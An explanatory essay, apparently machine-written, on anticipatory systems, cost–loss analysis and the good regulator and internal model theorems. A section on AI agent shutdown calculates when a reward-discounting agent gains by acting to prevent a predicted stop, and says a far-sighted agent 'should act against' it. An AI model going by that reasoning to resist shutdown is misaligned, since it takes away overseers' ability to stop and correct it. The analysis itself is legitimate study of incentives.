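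A forecast's average error can be a poor guide to its value. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) considers a planner that picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost. It shows that the chosen plan's true cost exceeds the best plan's by at most 2g, where g is the largest gap between the predicted and true costs of any available plan. The bound is 2g because the model may underestimate the chosen plan's cost by g and overestimate the best plan's by g. A model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about the plan that looks best. However, a model that overestimates every plan's cost by the same amount still leads to the right choice.

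Correcting only the forecast errors that affect the chosen plan is not always better than correcting forecast errors in general. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) compared a targeted and a general correction of the same complexity on simulated data. The targeted correction reduced the expected cost by 2.6% and the general one by 3.2%, and the general one did better in all 200 repetitions. Knowing which errors affect the plan still helps in judging a forecast.

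### A decision after a warning

Suppose a disturbance has a 1% chance of happening. A cue appears in 90% of the cases where the disturbance is coming and in 5% of the others. In 10,000 cases, there are about 100 disturbances, and the cue appears before 90 of them. It also appears in 495 of the 9,900 harmless cases. That makes 585 cues in total, so the chance of a disturbance after a cue is 90/585, or 15.4%.

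If prevention always works and no repair is possible, it pays after a cue when it costs less than 15.4% of the loss. But suppose feedback could later repair four fifths of the loss. Prevention would then save only the remaining fifth, so it would have to cost less than 3.1% of the loss. In general, prevention pays if

cost of prevention < p × (1 − r) × loss

where p is the probability of the disturbance and r is the fraction of the loss that feedback can recover, after subtracting the cost of the repair. This is a simple form of what Preciado calls cost–loss analysis, which judges forecasts by the decisions that people make with them.

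To see the effect on a whole policy, let the loss be 1,000 and the cost of prevention 50. The average costs per case are:

| Policy | No repair possible | Four fifths repairable |
|---|---|---|
| Never prevent | 10.00 | 2.00 |
| Prevent after a cue | 3.93 | 3.13 |
| Always prevent | 50.00 | 50.00 |

Acting on the cue cuts the average loss by more than half when the damage is permanent. If feedback can repair most of the damage, waiting for the disturbance and then correcting its effects leads to a smaller loss than acting on the same cue.

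For a rare disturbance, false alarms matter more than missed cases. If the cue appeared before every disturbance instead of 90% of them, the chance of a disturbance after a cue would rise only from 15.4% to 16.8%. If the false alarm rate fell from 5% to 1% instead, the chance would rise to 47.6%.

### Irreversible losses

If a disturbance is irreversible, r is zero, so feedback no longer reduces the value of prevention. With the same cue, preventing a permanent loss is worth five times as much as preventing one that is four-fifths repairable. Ashby's mouse is the extreme case, and the mouse also cannot learn from the event.

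Some losses become irreversible only after a delay. Imagine a system in which a deviation doubles at each step and the controller can't push by more than 5 units:

x(t+1) = 2 x(t) + u(t), with u between −5 and 5.

Suppose a single push leaves x at 1, x doubles at each step, and a controller can subtract at most 5 after each doubling. Without any response, x becomes 2, then 4, then 8. A controller that starts when x is 4 can bring it down to 3, then 1, then 0. If it starts one step later, when x is 8, x rises to 11, then 17, and the controller can never bring it back down.

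Irreversible harm is a reason to act before the disturbance, but not always at the first sign of it. Suppose a second, independent and equally accurate cue will appear while there is still time to prevent the disturbance. A controller that waits for both cues acts in 106 of the 10,000 cases instead of 585, and the chance of a disturbance in those 106 cases is 77%. It also misses 19 disturbances instead of 10. If each loss is 1,000 and prevention costs 50, waiting for the second cue lowers the average cost from 3.93 to 2.43, even though every loss is permanent. If prevention cost only 5, acting on the first cue would be better, with an average cost of 1.29 instead of 1.95.

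Prevention can be irreversible too. People who pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading can't undo this if the fire never comes. When they decide whether to act, they have to count everything they would permanently lose.

### Shutdown of an AI agent

Whether it is worth acting before a predicted shutdown depends on how much the AI agent would lose when its run ends, and that depends on its objective. Unlike an animal, which loses everything its regulation was for when it dies, the agent loses something only if its objective counts what would have happened after the shutdown.

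Consider an agent that earns one unit of reward for every step it works. It discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, so a reward t steps away is worth γ^t now. A cue implies a 15.4% chance that someone will stop the agent n steps from now, and the agent could prevent this by giving up one unit of reward immediately. If the run would otherwise go on forever, the stop would cost

γ^n + γ^(n+1) + … = γ^n / (1 − γ).

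Multiplying this by 15.4% gives the expected loss, and prevention pays if the result is more than 1:

| Discount factor γ | Stop at the next step | Stop 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | almost 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 15.2 | 12.6 |

An agent with γ = 0.99 should act against a predicted stop whether it is one step or 20 steps away, and an agent with γ = 0.5 should act in neither case. An agent with γ = 0.9 should act against a stop at the next step but not against one 20 steps away. If it can still prevent the distant stop later by giving up the same amount of reward, it should wait until the stop is close, so discounting may only delay action. When γ is below about 0.87, the agent has no reason to act even against a stop at the next step.

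A short horizon also weakens the case for prevention. Without discounting, giving up this much reward to prevent a stop is worthwhile only if the agent would otherwise lose at least seven steps of reward. A myopic agent, which counts only the immediate result of each action, has no reason to give up any reward to prevent a later stop.

Many objectives implicitly count the time after a stop. An agent that adds up its rewards until the run ends scores higher in a longer run, because it earns nothing after a stop. If its score were the average reward per step worked, the stop in this example would not lower its score, since the average is one unit either way. If the agent received a penalty at every step instead of a reward, being stopped early would improve its total score.

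A shutdown can also be irreversible for the agent but not for its objective. Suppose the objective is a finished piece of software. If a person can restart the agent from its saved files, or another agent can take over, the shutdown may set the work back only a little. If four fifths of the loss can be recovered this way, the expected loss for the agent with γ = 0.9 falls from 1.38 to 0.28, and it no longer has a reason to prevent a stop at the next step. The agent with γ = 0.99 still does, because its expected loss is about 3.

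These figures describe the best action under a given objective, but an agent follows its trained policy, which may not pursue that objective or use the cue.

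## What is an anticipatory system, and can a machine be one?

An anticipatory system uses an internal model to predict what will happen later, and acts on that prediction now. Robert Rosen developed the idea to explain living things, but his definition also fits some machines. Rosen and several of his followers still hold that organisms anticipate in a way that no computer program can. Their argument is about the nature of life and has little bearing on whether a machine can act before a disturbance arrives.

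### Rosen's definition

*Anticipatory Systems* (Rosen, 2012), the second edition of a 1985 book, starts from a stricter definition of an anticipatory system, as one whose present change depends on future circumstances. Scientists had refused to study such systems because a cause can't come after its effect. Rosen avoided this problem by treating a prediction of the future event as the cause. He first worked on the idea in 1972 at the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a Californian think tank where people discussed planning and government. Planners change course because of a forecast, before the predicted event happens. Rosen came to believe that much of biology works this way too, down to the level of molecules.

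His scheme has three parts: an object system, a model of it, and effectors that act on the object system according to the model's output. Take a reservoir whose water is 90 cm below the top of the dam and rising by 10 cm an hour. The reservoir is the object system, a computer's equations for the water level are the model, and the siren and dam gates that the computer controls are the effectors. The computer calculates in a second or so that the water will reach the top in nine hours. It has to sound the siren six hours before it opens the gates, so that people downstream can leave. The siren must therefore sound within the next three hours, while the level is still normal. A model that took ten hours to calculate the next nine would be useless, which is why Rosen's model has to run faster than real time.

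*Interactomes, manufacturomes and relational biology* (Rietman, Colt and Tuszynski, 2011) has a diagram of such systems in which the controller sends its signals to the model as well as to the object system. Without these signals, the model would keep predicting a flood after the open gates had made one impossible.

Rosen asked what follows from having a predictive model, good or bad, rather than how to make good forecasts. A computer that controls a reservoir's gates using the wrong equations is still anticipatory in his sense, even though it may release water during a drought. He applied the definition to "natural systems", but he contrasted these with formal systems such as sets of equations, so the phrase doesn't exclude physical machines.

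### Models and simulations

Rosen used a diagram called the modelling relation to explain what makes something a model. His daughter, Judith Rosen, describes its four arrows in *Robert Rosen's Anticipatory Systems Theory* (2022). One arrow stands for the causes at work in a natural system. The other three connect that system to a formal one. Encoding turns observations into symbols, inference derives new symbols, and decoding turns those into a statement about the natural system. The formal system is a model if that statement matches what the causes produce.

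For example, a cup of tea at 80 °C stands in a room at 20 °C. Encoding subtracts the room's temperature from the tea's, which leaves 60. The rule of inference is that this number halves every 20 minutes, so after 40 minutes it is 15. Decoding adds the 20 back, which gives 35 °C. If a thermometer in the tea also reads 35 °C after 40 minutes, the two routes give the same result. This match covers only temperature, and the same rule may not help predict how the tea will taste.

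Rosen also distinguished a model, whose steps of inference correspond to causes in the natural system, from a simulation, which only has to reproduce the system's behaviour. A list of readings from yesterday's cup would also give 35 °C at 40 minutes, but it would still give 35 °C if the room were at 10 °C today. The rule includes the room's temperature as a cause, so it halves the initial 70-degree gap between cup and room twice, to 17.5 degrees, and gives 27.5 °C. In practice the difference between a model and a simulation can be one of degree, since a long enough list could cover every likely room temperature.

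### Forward activation

In Rosen's main biochemical example, a cell turns substance A0 into A1, A1 into A2 and A2 into A3, using a different enzyme for each step. The cell needs a steady amount of A2, but the supply of A0 comes from outside and varies. In forward activation, A0 also speeds up the last enzyme, which removes A2, so this enzyme is already working faster when the extra material reaches it. Cells do this when they break down sugar, where fructose 1,6-bisphosphate activates pyruvate kinase, an enzyme several steps further along.

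The activation has to follow a particular course. *Feed-forward activation in a theoretical first-order biochemical pathway* (1996) analyses the three-step chain with simple rates, where k1, k2 and k3 describe how fast the three enzymes work. The amounts then change as follows:

change in A1 per minute = k1 A0 − k2 A1

change in A2 per minute = k2 A1 − k3 A2

For A2 to stay at a set point s, the second line must be zero when A2 equals s, so k3 must equal k2 A1 / s. The last enzyme responds to A0 and not to A1, but the first line allows us to eliminate A1:

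change in k3 per minute = k2 (k1 A0 / s − k3)

An enzyme that starts at the right strength and follows this equation keeps A2 constant whatever A0 does. It needs no signal from A2.

Suppose k1, k2 and s are all 1, and A0 suddenly doubles from 1 to 2. The table compares a matched enzyme with one that A0 doesn't affect and one whose activity doubles at once.

| Minutes after A0 doubles | k3 of the matched enzyme | A2 with the matched enzyme | A2 with no activation | A2 with instant activation |
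|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 1.00 | 1.59 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.99 |

After six seconds, the matched enzyme is almost 10% faster. Without activation, A2 would have risen by only about 0.5% by then, so a feedback controller would have had almost no error to respond to. The instant response comes too early and removes A2 faster than the chain can replace it, so A2 falls by a quarter.

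The equation for k3 has the same form as the equation for A1, and in this sense the enzyme contains a very small model of the chain. Rietman and colleagues call such models implicit, and cite the genes for the bacterium *E. coli*'s swimming motor and part of the regulatory network in liver cells as real examples of anticipatory systems. Unlike the reservoir computer, this model does not run ahead of what it models, since k3 rises exactly in step with A1. It is predictive only because the amount of A0 now indicates how much A2 there would otherwise be later.

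An ordinary resistor-capacitor circuit obeys the same equation as k3. If the enzyme anticipates, it seems that a circuit doing the same job in a chemical plant would too.

### Why the future is not a cause

The right-hand side of the equation for k3 contains only present values. A0 affects the enzyme now and, by a separate route, affects A2 later. If a chemist removed all the A1 before the second enzyme could convert it, the extra A2 would never appear, but k3 would still have risen. The prediction would have caused that rise despite being false, since an event that never happens can't cause anything.

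In her preface to the second edition of *Anticipatory Systems*, Judith Rosen gives two examples from gardening. Growers get poinsettias to flower in time for Christmas by imitating the conditions that come before flowering in the plant's native environment. This works because the plant has no access to the season itself. In western New York, native plants start to become dormant in August, when the days shorten, but many of the garden flowers sold there are perennials from places without such winters. They don't respond to the shorter days and keep blooming until the first frost kills them. In *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, Louie (2010), a former student of Robert Rosen, also concludes that anticipatory systems do not violate causality, though he considers purpose an integral part of science.

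### Weak and strong anticipation

Daniel Dubois, a researcher who organised conferences on anticipatory computing, distinguishes weak from strong anticipation. Anticipation is weak when a system relies on a model to predict events, as Rosen's anticipatory systems do. It is strong when it is part of the system's own dynamics and no separate model makes a forecast.

Dubois writes some strongly anticipatory systems as equations with the next state on both sides. Here is one for a population x, where 1 is the most the environment can hold:

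x(t+1) = 4 x(t) (1 − x(t+1))

Growth this year seems to depend on how crowded next year will be. But solving for x(t+1) gives

x(t+1) = 4 x(t) / (1 + 4 x(t)),

which contains only the present state. Starting from 0.2, the population goes to 0.44, 0.64 and 0.72, and settles at 0.75. With x(t) in the brackets instead of x(t+1), it would jump about chaotically. The dependence on the future was a way of writing the equation. (Some of Dubois's equations have two solutions for the next state, and then something else has to choose between them.)

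Strong anticipation also occurs between two coupled systems. Let x change according to some rule f, and let y follow the same rule with a correction based on its own past:

rate of change of x = f(x)

rate of change of y = f(y) + k (x(t) − y(t − τ))

Suppose y is ahead of x by a time τ, so that y(t) = x(t + τ). Then y(t − τ) equals x(t), the correction is zero, and y follows the rule f alone, as x will a little later. So y can stay ahead of x indefinitely. If τ is short enough and k is suitable, y also returns to this lead after a small disturbance. Physicists have produced this effect in lasers and electronic circuits.

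y stays ahead of x only while x keeps following f. If a sudden disturbance from outside both systems knocks x off course, y receives no sign of it until x has moved, so y responds no earlier than a feedback controller would. Circuits also show strong anticipation, so it isn't evidence that organisms can do something machines can't. Whether y's copy of f counts as a model is part of a wider debate about whether regulation needs one.

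### How anticipatory systems fail

A model has a fixed set of variables, but the system it models can be affected by things the model leaves out. Suppose a new side reaction in the chain of reactions starts to use up a fifth of the A1. The last enzyme still responds to A0 as before, and A2 settles 20% below its set point. Since no signal from A2 reaches the enzyme, the shortfall is permanent.

Judith Rosen emphasises that an outdated model produces predictions just as a good one does, so the error can be found only by comparing them with what happens in the natural system. Her example is a satnav that directs drivers onto a mountain road after a rockslide has destroyed it. She expects every model to go out of date eventually, because everything changes. That may be true, but the time it takes varies enormously, since a satnav map may be wrong within a week and astronomers can predict eclipses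 centuries ahead.

Robert Rosen also concluded that a whole system can fail while each of its parts works properly. The side reaction is one example, since none of the three original enzymes has changed. Small changes in the parts can also combine to cause a failure. Suppose a biologist tests each part of the chain separately and passes any that is within 10% of its original strength. If the first enzyme has become 10% weaker and the effect of A0 on the last enzyme has become 10% stronger, both pass. But A2 then settles at 0.9/1.1 of its set point, or about 18% below it, which is too low for a cell that can tolerate a drop of only 15%.

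Rietman and colleagues also consider the reverse possibility, that the failure of any part brings down the whole. They reject it for real cells and factories because these have spare capacity. They cite experiments in which biologists deleted yeast genes one at a time, and put the share of critical genes at about 20%. So the health of the parts is a poor guide to the health of the whole in both directions.

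Feedback would reduce the error without any information about its cause, as in the room with the failed radiator. For example, the last enzyme could also slow down when A2 was scarce. Feedback can't detect a fault in the sensor it relies on, but it measures the quantity that matters, while forward activation measures only something that used to predict that quantity. A system can also use feedback to correct its model, as a model predictive controller does.

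### Rosen's theory of ageing

Rosen applied this idea to ageing in his 1978 paper "Cells and senescence", which *Vintage biological frameworks* (2024), a commentary on older biological theories, quotes at length. He thought experiments had established only that lines of dividing cells age, and asked whether this was enough to explain why whole organisms do. Nearly all the research he reviewed concerned the states of individual cells. If a network can fail without the failure of any component, such research can't be enough to explain ageing in organisms, however good the data. He recommended first studying simpler networks, such as groups of coupled oscillators that fall out of step.

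On this account, an organism ages partly because its many internal predictions slowly become inaccurate. Rietman and colleagues describe how organisms replace worn enzymes, or destroy a failing cell and grow another, and treat this as the way organisms correct a drifting model. Replacement works when the part has changed, but if the part's surroundings have changed instead, an identical replacement has the same outdated model. A fresh copy of the last enzyme, for example, would leave A2 just as far below its set point.

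Rosen complained that every observation about ageing could fit every theory of it. His own theory has the same weakness, because it is compatible with a lifespan of any length unless someone can measure how far an organism's internal models have drifted and how much drift is fatal.

### Rosen's argument against machines

The claim that organisms differ from all machines comes mainly from Rosen's 1991 book *Life Itself*. It depends on whether a system makes the things that produce its parts. A factory makes a car's engine, and the car plays no part in making the factory. In a cell, enzymes turn food into products, and the cell uses those products to make more enzymes. Something must also maintain the machinery that makes the enzymes, and something must maintain that in turn. Rosen avoided an endless series by having the cell's own products do this maintenance. He called such a system closed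 to efficient causation, meaning that everything that makes something in the system is itself made within it.

Roughly, Rosen's argument starts by defining a mechanism as a natural system whose every model a computer program can simulate. He argued that one can always divide a mechanism's models into separate parts and recombine them without loss. In a system that can be divided this way, tracing what makes each part leads outside the system or goes on forever, but never leads back in a circle. Because organisms contain such circles, Rosen concluded that they are not mechanisms, and that every organism has at least one model that no computer program can simulate.

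In a 2006 paper in *Artificial Life*, Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho found some of this proof's central terms ill-defined and concluded that the proof was wrong. Louie argued in 2007 that they had used the wrong definition of a mechanism and that this invalidated their whole assessment. Chu and Ho defended their position in the same journal. In an introduction to *Anticipatory Systems*, Mihai Nadin finds Louie's reply convincing, but he is a long-standing advocate of Rosen's work and already shared the conclusion.

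If the outcome depends on how a mechanism is defined, the proof alone can't show that real cells have the structure it needs. Circularity alone doesn't make a system impossible to compute, either. Rietman and colleagues write Rosen's loop as f = f(f), a function that produces itself when applied to itself. Programmers can write such a function in one line, because a function that returns its input will return itself when given itself. A defender of Rosen can reply that a program doesn't build the computer it runs on, so the real maker is still outside the program. This is a fair point about what it takes to be alive, but it isn't an example of something the program fails to calculate.

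Rietman and colleagues also tested a condition that later theorists had added to make Rosen's loop work mathematically. It requires a cell to have roughly equal numbers of starting substances, products, enzymes and repair processes. They concluded that cells probably don't meet this condition, and that the boundary between living and non-living systems remains an open problem.

Even if Rosen's proof is sound, it shows only that some model of an organism is not computable, which is also how Louie put it in the title of the 2007 reply. Other models of the same organism may still be computable. To conclude that computers can't anticipate, one would also have to show that anticipation needs the part of the organism that no program can simulate. Forward activation is a counterexample, because it is a case of anticipation and a pocket calculator can solve the equation that describes it.

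### Nadin's version

"In folly ripe. In reason rotten" (Nadin, 2017) makes the broader claim that everything artificial is reactive and only living things anticipate. Nadin thinks computation by fixed rules can at most mimic the creative side of life. The argument relies partly on proofs from the 1930s by Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Kurt Gödel that no mechanical procedure can decide the truth of every mathematical statement. But a computer managing a reservoir only needs to calculate when that reservoir will overflow, which doesn't require a procedure that works for every possible question.

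In the introduction to Rosen's book, Nadin adds arguments based on the nature of living things. Unlike machines, animals can cope with ambiguous input. A stone can fall the same way twice, but a cat is slightly different after each fall. A complete description of a living process might have to be infinitely long. Engineers can model every past oil spill and still be unable to predict the next one.

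These are reasons to expect that machines will predict some things badly, not that they can't predict at all, and Nadin accepts that machines can handle what is regular and repetitive. The demand for a complete description also conflicts with Rosen's own modelling relation, in which a model only has to match its object in the behaviour of interest. For example, adding the chemistry of the leaves would not improve the tea's equation.

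Much of the disagreement is about how to define anticipation, as the example of a missile defence system shows. Nadin describes a system that receives information about a launch, predicts the missile's path and aims at it. He compares it to a frog catching an insect, which he calls a classic example of anticipation, but says the defence system only reacts. The system does anticipate by Rosen's definition, because it has an object, a model that runs faster than the missile flies, and an effector that acts on the result.

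### The argument in 2026

Two papers from 2026 develop the idea that life has an organisation machines lack. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue in *From Maps to Metabolism* that computation is a description an observer imposes on a physical process. A robot's sensors turn light and pressure into numbers, its program manipulates the numbers, and its motors turn the results into movement. They argue that the program can't give the robot any experience of the world because it deals only with numbers. They base consciousness on metabolism instead, but leave open whether engineers could one day build something with the right physical organisation.

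Their conclusion is about consciousness, and their reasoning doesn't carry over to anticipation. They point out, following the philosopher John Searle, that a computer model of a storm is not a storm. But a computer can produce a real forecast of a storm, and a captain or a ship's autopilot can act on it by staying in port.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, start from self-producing organisation like Rosen's, and add the fact that its parts wear out and need renewal at different speeds. They distinguish four properties that other writers often run together:

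- A system has autonomy if it regenerates the structures that hold it together.
- It is goal-directed if it tends to keep itself viable.
- It is an agent if an anticipatory organisation that arises within it changes how it deals with its surroundings.
- It is open-ended if it can also rebuild the range of things it is able to do.

A thermostat and a cell both keep something stable, but the thermostat's user sets its target, while the cell's target comes from what the cell needs to survive. López-Díaz and Gershenson think this difference matters a great deal. They still treat internal purpose as one property among several, to be looked for by experiment in chemical, living and artificial systems, rather than as a test that separates every organism from every possible machine. Their position is more cautious than Rosen's or Nadin's, and it would allow for a machine that met the conditions.

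### Artificial anticipatory agents

While this dispute continued, computer scientists were building agents that used predictions. In 1997, Paul Davidsson described a software agent modelled closely on Rosen's scheme. Its lower layer, the Reactor, was a set of simple rules for responding to each situation. Its upper layer, the Anticipator, used a model of the world to predict, step by step, where these rules would lead. If they led to an undesirable state, the Anticipator changed the rules before the agent reached it. The model treated every agent, including the agent itself, as purely reactive, which kept the calculation short. In simulations, these agents outperformed agents that had only the reactive rules.

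In a 2003 book on adaptive learning systems, Martin Butz, Olivier Sigaud and Pierre Gérard defined anticipatory behaviour functionally, as behaviour that depends on predictions, expectations or beliefs about the future as well as on the past and present. The definition does not mention metabolism, self-production or what the system is made of. Giovanni Pezzulo and others used similar ideas in MindRaces, a European project on robots.

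Butz and colleagues distinguish several ways an agent can use predictions. It may predict only how much reward each action will bring, without predicting what will happen. It may use predictions to decide what to look at. Or it may predict future states of the world and choose its actions accordingly, which matches Rosen's scheme most closely. They also include behaviour that suits the future without any prediction, because evolution or a designer built it in.

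An experimenter can test the functional definition by changing a system's prediction and nothing else. If someone changes the reservoir computer's forecast to show no flood, and the siren stays silent while the water rises, the siren depended on the forecast. The same test would work on a frog if a biologist could change its prediction as precisely.

### Who acts first

The functional definition is enough to decide whether an AI agent acts before a disturbance. Suppose a program reads a notice that its server will shut down at midnight, predicts that its unsaved work will be lost, and saves the files at eleven. It has acted before the shutdown and because of a prediction. If Rosen was right about life, the program is not an organism, but that doesn't change when or why it saved the files. An operator who planned to stop a program unexpectedly would therefore be mistaken to assume that it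 couldn't act first because it isn't alive.

Why a system acts at all is a different question. The origin of its goals is relevant here, as is López-Díaz and Gershenson's distinction between the thermostat and the cell. The program's goal came from its training or instructions, so a machine that can predict its own shutdown will not necessarily try to prevent it.

The functional definition may require more than an agent needs to act before a disturbance. An agent that always saves its files at eleven out of habit is also ready for a midnight shutdown, without predicting it. But if the notice moves the shutdown to half past ten, an agent that predicts can save its files earlier, while the agent with the habit loses its work.

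## Must an agent that copes with disturbances contain a model of them?

An agent can cope with a few disturbances without a model in the everyday sense, by having a fixed response to each. Several theorems show that a model becomes necessary under stricter conditions, such as when a controller must regulate perfectly even though its settings are slightly wrong, or when an agent must succeed at a wide range of tasks with many steps. But "model" means different things in these theorems, from a simple pairing of states with responses to a full set of probabilities for what happens next, so proving that an agent has one kind of model may be no evidence that it has another. None of the theorems shows that an agent must be able to predict its own permanent shutdown.

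### The good regulator theorem

The best-known answer is the title of a paper Ashby wrote with the engineer Roger Conant, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). They set out to show that anyone who designs a regulator has to build a model of the system. They also hoped to give brain research a theoretical basis, since a brain that keeps its owner alive would then have to model its surroundings.

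Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns a system, a regulator and the outcomes that the two produce together. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, the bird's flight belongs to the system, the hunter's brain is the regulator, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes vary, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state of the system.

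The proof uses a regulator that breaks this rule. Suppose a regulator heats a room sometimes to 20 °C and sometimes to 21 °C when the system is in the same state, and that 70% of all outcomes, across every state, are 20 °C and 30% are 21 °C. The entropy of the outcomes is 0.88 bits. If the regulator chose 20 °C more often in that state and the split became 80% to 20%, the entropy would fall to 0.72 bits, so the original regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator may have several responses to one state only if they all lead to the same outcome, and then it can drop all but one of them without loss.

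Because of that last step, the theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. If a room has two identical heaters and the controller tosses a coin to choose between them, the temperature may be perfect even though the controller can respond differently to the same disturbance. Conant and Ashby accept that such a regulator is optimal but not a model, and call it unnecessarily complex. The word "every" in their title is therefore too broad for what they proved.

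The word "model" is misleading too. In the proof, a regulator is a model of a system if some rule assigns one response to each state of the system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that a regulator with the same response to every state would qualify. (Ashby's table of 1956 excluded this way of succeeding, because he assumed that no single response leads to the same outcome for two disturbances. The 1970 theorem doesn't include that assumption.)

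*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly. People usually want a model so that they can work out that state from limited information, but this regulator already knows it. For example, the thermostat in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* measures fluctuations in the outside temperature, which an ordinary household thermostat doesn't do.

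A regulator can also achieve low entropy without achieving anything desirable. In a discussion of Wentworth's essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights the garbage succeeds only on some days, while one that does nothing gets the same filthy streets every day and so counts as the better regulator. Another commenter replies that Conant and Ashby openly defined success as low entropy and never claimed that it was desirable. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means that the theorem isn't about keeping a variable near a desired target.

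The paper's example of a cow is more informative about anticipation. If ice-cold air blows past a cow with a sensitive temperature recorder in its brain, the recorded temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold before the blood cools. The cow also has a feedback reflex, which normally acts only as a reserve. The theorem applies to both kinds of control, so an animal can be a "model" in the 1970 sense whether it acts in advance or waits for an error.

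### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth looked for conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. In this version, the regulator receives some evidence about the system, stores part of it, and later receives a second input that determines which decision it faces.

Suppose a gardener reads the weather reports in the evening and leaves a note for a colleague who won't see the reports. In the morning, a supplier offers to protect the greenhouse from frost for a percentage of the plants' value. If the price is always 30%, the note needs only one word, "accept" or "refuse". If the price could be anything, the note has to give the probability of frost. For any two different probabilities, there is some price at which the colleague should accept under one and refuse under the other, so a vaguer note could lead to the wrong decision.

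Wentworth's theorem generalises this example. The stored information must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the evidence, if four conditions hold:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- It has to keep early information until a later decision.
- It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The later decisions are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities would change at least one of them.

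If the third condition fails, the gardener can leave the complete weather reports, and the note need not contain a calculated probability. If the fourth fails, a one-word note may be enough. Real agents are rarely optimal and may have plenty of memory, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But the fourth condition suggests that an agent needs a fuller model when it must prepare for more kinds of decision.

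### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more precise result for feedback controllers. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) proved that to remove an error completely, and to keep doing so when the system's parameters change slightly, a linear controller needs feedback from the regulated variable and, inside the feedback loop, a model of the rule that generates the disturbance and reference signals.

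A constant disturbance follows a simple rule, which is that its next value equals its present one. The sum S in integral action follows the same rule whenever the error is zero, which is why it can cancel a steady draught. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) gives this as the familiar case.

A different disturbance needs a different memory. Suppose a faulty ventilation system cools our room by 2 degrees in one step, warms it by 2 degrees in the next, and so on. The rule is now that the next value is minus the present one. A matching controller can use

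u = −0.5 x + m

where m changes to −m − 0.5x at each step. The deviation is −2 degrees after one step, then 1.4, −0.58 and 0.13, and it is below 0.01 after eight steps. By then m switches between about 2 and −2 by itself, always opposite to the disturbance.

| Controller | Deviation with a steady draught | Size of the swings with alternating air |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 1.11 |
| Feedback | −2.86 | 1.54 |
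| Feedback with integral action | 0 | 1.60 |
| Feedback with alternating memory | −2.11 | 0 |

Each kind of memory removes only the disturbance that follows the same rule. Integral action makes the alternating swings larger than they would be with no controller, because each correction arrives as the air changes direction.

Ashby's argument about error-controlled regulators helps to explain the theorem. An error of zero carries no information about the disturbance, so a controller that keeps cancelling a changing disturbance must produce the cancelling signal itself. To do that, the controller's state has to follow the same rule as the disturbance.

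A controller with a sensor in the ventilation duct could manage without the rule by measuring each gust and offsetting it with the heater. But, as with any feedforward, part of the swings would remain if the heater were stronger than expected. With the alternating memory, the swings still disappear, because m keeps changing until the error is zero. A controller therefore needs a copy of the rule only to cancel the disturbance exactly despite such mismatches. Without a copy, it can still reduce the disturbance, or cancel it if the sensor is perfectly calibrated.

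Wonham later proved a version for systems with a finite number of states, whether linear or not. In this version, the controller contains a faithful copy of the dynamics of the outside signal's source if four conditions hold. The whole system must settle into a pattern set by the signal, regulation must then be perfect, only an error can influence the controller from outside, and the controller's behaviour must reflect every difference between the source's states.

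Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, examine assumptions of this kind and find some of them very strong. One is that only errors outside the target range affect the controller. A controller that has to keep a room within half a degree of its target despite random gusts doesn't meet this condition, because it can never stop responding to the room. Another assumption is that, once regulation has succeeded, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this hard to motivate. Without it, they can still show that the controller models the whole system, including itself, but not that it models the environment in particular. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, notes that the original theorem is a linear result, and that nonlinear versions with equally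 strong guarantees need extra assumptions.

Baltieri and colleagues define a model as a simplified system that keeps in step with the original. A 12-hour watch is a model of a 24-hour clock because each position of the watch stands for two times of day, and both devices advance together. The definition also allows trivial models. If a house contains a clock that nothing else in the house affects, the clock is a model of the house and clock together, though it provides no information about the rest of the house. An outside designer can describe the correspondence between the two systems even if it isn't a component that the controller consults.

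The internal model principle also has little to do with foreseeing a new event. The room with the alternating memory still cooled by 2 degrees in the first step, like every room with only feedback. Its memory let it continue a pattern that had already begun.

### Beliefs attributed by an observer

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that covers every good regulator by changing what it means to have a model. The paper treats an agent and its environment as two coupled machines and chooses a "good set" of their combined states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty group of states that the coupled system can never leave once inside.

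A simple thermostat meets this definition. Suppose a room warms by 1 degree per step when the heater is on and cools by 1 degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, and leaves it as it is at 20 °C. If the room starts at 19 °C with the heater on, the system repeats four states forever:

| Heater | Temperature |
|---|---|
| On | 19 °C |
| On | 20 °C |
| Off | 21 °C |
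| Off | 20 °C |

An observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 °C, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21 °C. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 °C, heated it for one step and then read 21 °C would conclude that it was at 21 °C, which is consistent with the thermostat's "belief" that it is at 20 or 21 °C. The thermostat's belief is vaguer, but Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget information.

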